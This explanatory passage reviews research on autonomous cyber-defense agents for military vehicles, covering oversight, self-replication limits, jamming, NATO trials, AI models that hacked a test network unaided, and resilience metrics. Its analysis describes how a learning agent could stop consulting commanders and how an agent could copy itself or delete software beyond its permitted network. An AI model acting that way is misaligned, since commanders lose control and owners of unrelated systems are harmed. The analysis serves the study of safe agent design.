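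Learning makes it even harder to control agents in advance. In the 2019 report by Kott and colleagues, Kott and Alessandro Guarino pointed out that training changes an agent, so armies would need new ways to certify it. An agent that keeps learning during a mission will also differ from the version that passed the final test. Kott and Guarino even considered letting agents revise their own goals, but left open how far designers should allow this.

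In the same report, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar suggested several remedies for critical systems. Developers could prove mathematically that an agent's behavior stays within certain limits, or test it far more extensively. They could also install three different versions and let a majority vote decide each action. Voting helps if the versions make different mistakes, so it helps less if all three learned from the same misleading data. It also requires more computing power, which a vehicle may not have to spare.

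Kott left people some role in the fight. In exceptional cases, his 2023 chapter allows the agent to contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or destroy itself. This is consistent with his warning about intervention if the agent starts the handover when it reaches the limits of its ability. But the agent can contact a controller only if the link works, and self-destruction leaves the computer without its defender. An enemy who learned how to trigger self-destruction could win easily. In 2019, the NATO group still listed the fail-safe process, including when an agent should use it, among its research problems.

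Ko is less willing than Kott to leave a running agent alone. He wants skilled people to monitor automated tools and sometimes step in when the tools do something unintended. He argues that even mathematically verified software can fail in a situation its developers did not consider, and cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose cockpit software repeatedly forced the aircraft's nose down. He also asks who would be responsible if an autonomous defender took down infrastructure because of an undiscovered bug. Under Kott's approach, much of the responsibility would fall on the designers and testers, because they make the important choices before the agent runs.

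### Commanding machines that people do not understand

To shape an agent in advance, commanders must say exactly what they want. Kott and Alberts (2017), in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, doubted that commanders would do this well. People give vague orders and leave many assumptions unspoken, and human subordinates fill in the gaps. Machines need formal goals and priorities, which Kott and Alberts expected people to find "difficult and infuriating" to provide. The order "Protect the vehicle", for example, leaves unclear whether an agent may switch off the radio for a minute while the crew is calling for help.

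Kott and Alberts compared people with machines at each task in a military headquarters. They expected machines to be better at adjusting a plan as events change, because machines work faster, handle more information and have no pride invested in earlier decisions. The same speed would make it hard for people to understand or trust what the machines were doing. They expected machines to be worse at explaining their reasoning, negotiating with people, handling situations unlike any in their models and noticing a clever deception hidden in the data. The last two weaknesses matter a great deal for an agent whose opponent is trying to surprise and deceive it.

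Some of these judgments are out of date. Current AI systems explain their decisions in fluent language, although the explanation may not match the process that produced the decision. Kott and Alberts were also too optimistic in expecting machines to handle information without bias, because a system trained on unrepresentative data will reproduce the data's distortions.

They proposed giving each decision to whoever is competent to make it, has the necessary information and can work with the others it affects. In a vehicle under cyberattack, for example, the agent could decide whether to quarantine a file, while the crew decides whether the vehicle can do without its radio. People would stay involved without having to follow every event inside the computer. This division would fail when the crew has no time to answer, so the agent would need instructions for that case.

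Trust is a further condition, since commanders delegate decisions to subordinates they trust. Kott wrote in 2023 that users would come to trust an agent gradually, by seeing it do the right things for the right reasons over many events. He wanted the agent to help by reporting its actions, how it chose them and what information it used. But serious attacks on a given vehicle may be rare, so most of this experience would have to come from exercises. Good behavior in exercises is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform against an enemy who has prepared something new.

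### Hiding, surviving and copying

Malware designed to face an agent will try to destroy it first. Kott and colleagues therefore required the agent to hide, defend itself and, in exceptional cases of military necessity, copy itself to another friendly device. In their scenario, the agent splits a message into small pieces, disguises them as ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes.

Malware uses the same methods, which make an agent harder to supervise. The NATO group required each agent to report on request, so that a controller could judge whether to trust it, and Kott added that an agent must not deceive friendly agents or operators. To follow both rules, the agent has to know who is friendly. It may reveal itself to an enemy impersonating the controller, or withhold its report from the real controller if it is too suspicious.

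A captured agent would be especially dangerous because it would have an administrator's privileges. Edlira Dushku and Luigi Mancini proposed using a security chip to check the agent's software, but noted that existing chips make this check when the computer starts and miss later attacks. They also warned that a captured agent could mislead other agents that learn from it.

Because the agent can copy itself, it can be compared to "good viruses", programs that spread from computer to computer to do something useful. Igor Muttik examined the risks of such programs in a 2008 talk at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and Kott acknowledged that critics had rejected the idea. He and the NATO group argued that the criticism did not apply to their agent because it would copy itself only under explicit conditions, to computers that had authorized it, and because only armed forces would use it.

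By 2023, Kott was also proposing such agents for self-driving cars and other civilian systems. He kept the first reason and dropped the second. His case for the agents therefore depends on their being authorized, which does distinguish them from a virus, but the argument only works if the limits on copying hold.

Michael De Lucia, Allison Newcomb and Kott took seriously the danger that an agent could spread beyond its intended network, as the Morris worm of 1988 and Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had done. They suggested that several other devices should have to approve each copy of an agent, and that an agent outside its permitted network should remove or destroy itself. They said these controls needed more research.

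Their own scenario shows why, because Blue-17 replaces the agent on a neighboring device after failing to get a usable answer from anyone, so it could not have obtained approval from several devices. The NATO group bans destructive actions outside the agent's own computer, though one could argue that the neighboring device's software amounts to consent, since it accepts authenticated copies. But if jamming garbles messages in both directions, two healthy agents could each classify the other as captured by the enemy and try to overwrite it.

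The boundary rule has a different weakness. It requires the agent to know where the boundary is. Suppose testers put an agent on a practice network and tell it that every computer there is part of the exercise, but a configuration error has connected the network to real systems. The agent could delete software on computers it has no permission to touch. A limit enforced by software outside the agent would be safer than one that depends on the agent's judgment of where it is.

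### When the command node does not answer

De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott also worried about what an agent might learn from jamming. In the scenario, Blue-17 contacts its command node and gets no reply. They did not want the agent to conclude that such requests are generally useless and stop making them.

An agent that learns from scores could easily learn to stop asking people for instructions. Suppose it asks in twenty fights and the enemy jams the link every time. Each request takes a few seconds, during which the malware does more damage, so the fights in which the agent waits end with lower scores. Once the agent has learned to skip the request, it does not ask even when the link is good, and its commanders have lost control of it although nothing is blocking their messages. Designers could prevent this by making the request a fixed rule that learning cannot change, or by training the agent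 on enough cases in which asking helps.

A fixed rule would not be enough, because the agent also needs to know what to do when no answer comes. Dushku and Mancini described an agent that asks the command node whether to delete a suspicious application. It follows an authenticated reply where it can, but decides for itself if it receives nothing. An enemy who jams the link can therefore remove human control whenever they choose, perhaps just after planting signs that will provoke a harmful response.

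De Lucia and his co-authors mentioned a more cautious alternative, in which the agent waits for a human analyst whenever it has low or moderate confidence that it has found an attack. If jamming then cut the agent off from the analyst, a doubtful threat would be left untouched. A compromise would be to limit an isolated agent to steps it can reverse, such as quarantining a file, and to allow deletion only when it is nearly certain. The agent would sometimes respond too weakly, but its mistakes would be easier to repair.

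### Weapons and attacks on enemy computers

Kott set a stricter limit on autonomy for weapons than for cyber defense. In 2018, he repeated his 2015 expectation that people would keep control of weapons if combatants obeyed a ban on autonomous ones. He noted that the US Department of Defense already strongly restricted such weapons, but said nobody could predict what other countries would decide. In 2015, he and colleagues had cited an open letter in which many scientists called for a ban, and wrote that they fully shared its concern about an AI arms race.

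The prediction is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Kott's case for autonomous cyber defense is that people are too slow and communications too unreliable, and both problems also affect weapons. If one side ignored a ban, the other would feel the same pressure to remove people from its decisions. Killing someone is morally different from deleting a file on one's own computer, which justifies a stricter rule for weapons but does not make an enemy more likely to follow it.

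The line is also unclear for cyberattacks. In a 2018 paper, Kott included munitions with "cyber effects" on the enemy among those he wanted people to control. Yet he also predicted in that paper that autonomous agents would carry out most cyber and electronic actions, both offensive and defensive. Ko warns that the techniques behind autonomous defense can also be used for attack, so a ban that covers only physical weapons would leave much of this cyber competition unrestricted.

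Thomas and Drašar proposed that when an agent runs on a system that can kill, a person should make the final decision on any lethal action. Alternatively, designers could physically separate the weapons from the parts of the system the agent can reach. This would stop a faulty or captured agent from firing them, but the agent could no longer protect the weapons' own computers, so an army would need another way to defend them.

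## How the agents and the forecasts have done when tested

In 2019, Kott and his NATO colleagues knew of no agent that could do what they proposed. They called the remaining research problems "very substantial", but thought the necessary techniques were not far beyond what researchers already had. They published an eight- or nine-year roadmap with three phases, each ending with a test.

| Approximate length | What developers would build | Test at the end |
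|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Planning and carrying out actions, on a small computer | Compare the agent's plans for repairing an infected system with those of experienced human defenders |
| 3 years | Learning, a structured model of the surroundings, and ways to handle conflicting goals | Restore acceptable performance within a few attempts after the malware changes its behavior |
| 3–4 years | Cooperation between agents, work with people, stealth and trustworthiness | Several agents together resolve an attack that none could handle alone |

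If work had started that autumn, the planning test would have come in late 2021, the learning test in late 2024 and the cooperation test in 2027 or 2028. The group did not say what level of performance would count as "acceptable".

### The 2021 prototype

An international working group spent 2021 building a prototype called AICAproto21, which could take a defensive action in response to an indication of an attack. The group tried only a narrow range of scenarios because it put most of its effort into the framework that connects the agent's parts. The group left automated reasoning for later, so the prototype was not ready for the planning test.

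The builders put the parts in containers, software packages that run on many kinds of computers. This made the prototype quick to build and easy to expand. But an agent must run several containers at once, which may overload the small computer in a drone or weapon. The builders wondered whether a single program, written from scratch, would save enough computing power to justify the extra work. They also found it hard to design connections that would suit many different outside systems.

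### A trial with six teams

In November 2022, Blakely, Billings and colleagues tested a prototype agent from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, at Cyber Coalition, NATO's annual cyber-defense exercise in Estonia. They gave the agent to three randomly chosen teams out of six and described the test in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (2023).

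Each team had to set up computers and a simulated power grid for an imaginary military base, then keep them running while the other teams attacked. According to Argonne National Laboratory, no team knew the scenario or the networks beforehand, and critical systems could fail if the power was out for more than ten minutes. The agent collected data, mapped the connections between attacks, network traffic and targets, and advised its team on what to do next.

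All six teams kept their grids online, so that result cannot show whether the agent helped. Benjamin Blakely, who led the experiment with NATO staff, and his colleagues also measured total system uptime and collected reports from the teams. Teams with the agent noticed important network activity or detected malware, according to SoS-VO's *NATO Tests AI's Ability to Protect Critical Infrastructure Against Cyberattacks* (2023). But these teams knew they had the agent, which may have influenced their reports, and Blakely worked for the laboratory that built it. He and his co-authors concluded that the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work.

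Six teams is also a very small sample. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so even if the teams with the agent had taken the top three places, the chance of that happening by luck would have been one in 20.

The trial also differed greatly from the situation Kott has in mind, a vehicle whose communications are jammed. The teams worked remotely from several countries, which requires good connections, and people were available throughout to act on the agent's advice.

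### Later work on defense

*Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found no autonomous cyber-defense system in operational use and judged that one was still years away. In *Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents for NATO* (2023), two NATO research groups were still designing their agents. They planned one type for a nation's protected core network and another for the user networks that connect to it, as well as a virtual laboratory to test both.

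Sarjakivi's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* reports a comparison much like the roadmap's planning test. It comes from Locked Shields 2025, a large NATO exercise in which teams defend a fictional country. Sarjakivi compared an AI agent's plans with those of 17 expert teams that had received the same scenario and orders, looking at what they chose to defend first and how they allocated people and resources. Sarjakivi concluded that an agent can greatly speed up planning if its designers give it the right information, but that people still need to work with it in a complex operation.

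The study appeared in February 2026, about four years after the roadmap's planning test would have taken place. Its task was also easier in some respects. The agent helped leaders plan an operation, whereas the roadmap called for an agent on a small computer to plan the repair of an infected system.

Other researchers use language models to help defenders prepare. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built the agent ALOHA ("Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation") on the language model Claude, according to insideHPC's *PNNL Enlists GenAI for Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). By automating an attacker's methods, such a tool can help defenders find weaknesses before an enemy does, but it does not do an AICA's job.

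### Attackers that work alone

The evidence for autonomous attackers is much stronger. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the British institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

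Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large improvement on challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results support Kott's premise that defenders will face software that plans and carries out attacks by itself. They do not show how well an agent would defend against it, because nobody was defending the Zero Energy network. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

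The results give less support to Kott's argument about speed. Five hours is long enough for human defenders to respond if they notice the intrusion, while the malware in the AICA scenario has to be stopped within seconds. But an attacker who takes hours to get in may need only seconds to do damage.

Attackers can improve without attack gaining the overall advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examined nine arguments that favor attackers and nine that favor defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI helps more. Defenders control how their networks are built and can watch what happens inside them, but they have to be reliable because an attacker needs only one success.

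### Measuring cyber resilience

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results. Kott had long given resilience priority over keeping attackers out. In the U.S. Army's *Army embraces resilience as cybersecurity strategy* (2020), he compared resilience to an immune system, which fights germs that will inevitably get into the body.

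An organization cannot tell whether it has become more resilient unless it measures resilience. In *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, Kott and Linkov (2021) argued that adding defenses may make a system worse, because each one gives the enemy something else to attack and may interfere with the other defenses or break the computer. They wanted engineers to measure the system's resilience with and without the added defenses.

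Kott and Linkov took materials testing as a model. An engineer can bend a metal sample repeatedly with a known force and count how many bends it survives. Similarly, experimenters could attack a system while it carries out a typical mission and record how well it keeps working. The comparison is imperfect because the strength of a cyberattack, unlike force, has no agreed unit of measurement. Kott and Linkov acknowledged that this needed research.

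Their starting point was the system's average performance during the mission, as a share of its normal performance:

*R* = AUC / (*F*(0) × *T*<sub>m</sub>)

Here *F*(0) is performance at the start, before the attack, and *T*<sub>m</sub> is the length of the mission. AUC, the "area under the curve", is performance added up over the whole mission. Suppose a truck has a 60-minute mission, and malware reduces its performance to 40% of normal for 10 minutes. The truck works normally for the other 50 minutes, so *R* = (50 × 1 + 10 × 0.4) / 60 = 0.9.

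A truck that stops for six minutes also scores 0.9, as does one that runs at 90% for the whole hour. A six-minute stop may be harmless on a supply run, but a missile defense system may have only seconds to recover. A poor defense can also get a high score if the test attack is weak. Kott and Linkov said the measure needed more research and that they were not yet offering a solution.

They suggested four checks for any measure of resilience. Repeated tests of the same system should give similar scores, and so should similar missions. Much stronger defenses should raise the score, and much stronger attacks should lower it. An exception may have a real cause, such as a weakness in the new defense, but otherwise it casts doubt on the measure. Experimenters would need to decide beforehand which defense they consider stronger, or they could explain away any exception.

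#### Separating the malware from the defense

An average cannot show whether a system did well because its defense was strong or because the malware was weak. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, proposed an equation to separate the two:

*dF*/*dt* = *B*(*F*<sub>N</sub> − *F*) − *MF*

The left side is the rate at which performance *F* changes, and *F*<sub>N</sub> is normal performance. *M* is how strongly the malware pushes performance down. *B* is how strongly the vehicle's "bonware" pushes performance back up. Bonware is their word for all the software and physical features that help the vehicle resist an attack and recover.

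If *M* and *B* stay constant, performance settles where the two effects balance, at *F*<sub>N</sub> × *B*/(*M* + *B*). For example, when the bonware is three times as strong as the malware, the vehicle settles at 75% of its normal performance. How fast it settles depends on *M* + *B*, so experimenters can estimate both values from one performance curve. The final level gives their ratio, and the speed gives their sum. In this simple version, the vehicle never fully recovers while the malware is active. Other versions let *M* and *B* change, as they would if an agent removed the malware.

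Kott's team also built a system to collect the data, described in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023). It connected a simulated military truck to vehicle-control computers from a Toyota test kit. The team imitated malware that keeps the engine's cooling fan running, which takes about 50 horsepower and a quarter of the available turning force from the wheels. The simulated defense detected the abnormal engine temperature, waited to rule out a brief fluctuation, then reinstalled the fan controller's software.

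They tried the attack at two points in an 800-second drive. Fuel efficiency fell by 10.76% in one case and 11.42% in the other while the attack had an effect. These figures compare an attacked truck with an unattacked one, so they do not measure how much damage the defense prevented. The team was able to produce and measure a repeatable attack, but the defense was a fixed response to one fault, far simpler than an AICA.

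*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes a later truck study by Weisman and colleagues as one of very few that measure resilience on a simulated test system. The paper proposes a different definition of resilience for computer networks, which prioritizes the defender's objectives and tracks how an attack develops. That definition could help distinguish a harmless interruption from one that ruins the mission.

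### Checking forecasts from the 1990s

Nobody can yet check Kott's predictions about the battlefield in 2050, but he has checked other people's older forecasts. In 2018, Kott and Philip Perconti, then director of the Army Research Laboratory, examined what writers in the 1990s had expected of military technology by 2020. They used a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the future of warfare, the findings of an Army study group, and a novel by Ralph Peters, a former Army intelligence officer.

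Kott and Perconti left out predictions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, predictions about purely naval or air technologies, and any that were too vague or sensitive to judge. After combining similar predictions, they had 81 statements. One was that a robotic ground vehicle would work as a scout.

Ten senior Army scientists, all civilians with doctorates, assessed the statements in their own fields. They made 637 assessments, at least four for each statement. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any country had a complete system that had passed its tests, a company was selling one, or someone was using one, even experimentally. Assessors could also give partial credit. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually took the prevailing view, but gave special weight to the most knowledgeable assessors and to clear published evidence.

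The average score was 0.76 out of 1. By a second measure, the share of statements that received at least half credit, accuracy was 0.81 (66 of 81). Kott and Perconti also judged that 72 statements, or 0.89, had pointed to research that had made significant progress and was still attracting investment. This measure is the most generous, since a prediction could count as correct even if nobody had built the system.

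| Type of technology | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The 38 statements about information technologies, which fill the top three rows, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies averaged 0.65. If half credit counts as correct, the forecasters were right about 36 of the 38 and 30 of the 43. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*P* = 0.0044). The difference is still significant if a prediction needs more than half credit to count as correct (*P* = 0.035).

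A 2002 study by Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because it was already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate.

#### How far to trust the scores

The study's biggest weakness is that it did not count technologies the forecasters missed, so a forecaster could get a perfect score while overlooking the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti acknowledged this and warned that an army that fails to foresee a critical technology may face a catastrophic surprise.

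They also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible if research goes well" into a firm prediction. This was unfair to cautious forecasters and made it impossible to tell whether they knew which of their predictions were doubtful. Because the assessors all worked for the Army, they may have shared a favorable view of technologies it was funding. They also made their judgments two years before the deadline, which could have lowered the scores, since some predictions they marked false could still have come true.

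Some predictions were easy to get right, such as that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that cameras would see in bad weather, day or night. A score of 0.76 does not show how much skill the forecasters had unless it is compared with the score of simple guesses.

Kott and Perconti contrasted their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference may come from the scoring, because Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, while Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020.

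#### What the study implies for Kott's own forecasts

The study gives some support to Kott's forecasts about sensors, networks and cyber-defense agents, because the earlier forecasters did best on information technologies. It gives less support to his forecasts about robotic vehicles. He also made his predictions for 2050 more than 30 years ahead, further than any forecast in the study.

Kott also predicts more than the study tested. He and Perconti counted an old prediction as true if one working system existed anywhere in the world, and they deliberately left out adoption because it depends on politics and military need as well as technology. But Kott expects networks of intelligent machines to dominate warfare, and he and his NATO colleagues thought AICAs were likely to become the main cyber fighters. Those predictions depend on how many systems armies buy and how well the systems work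 in combat.

The 2019 roadmap did not mention large language models. The omission matters because ALOHA and the models that broke into Zero Energy are both based on that technology.
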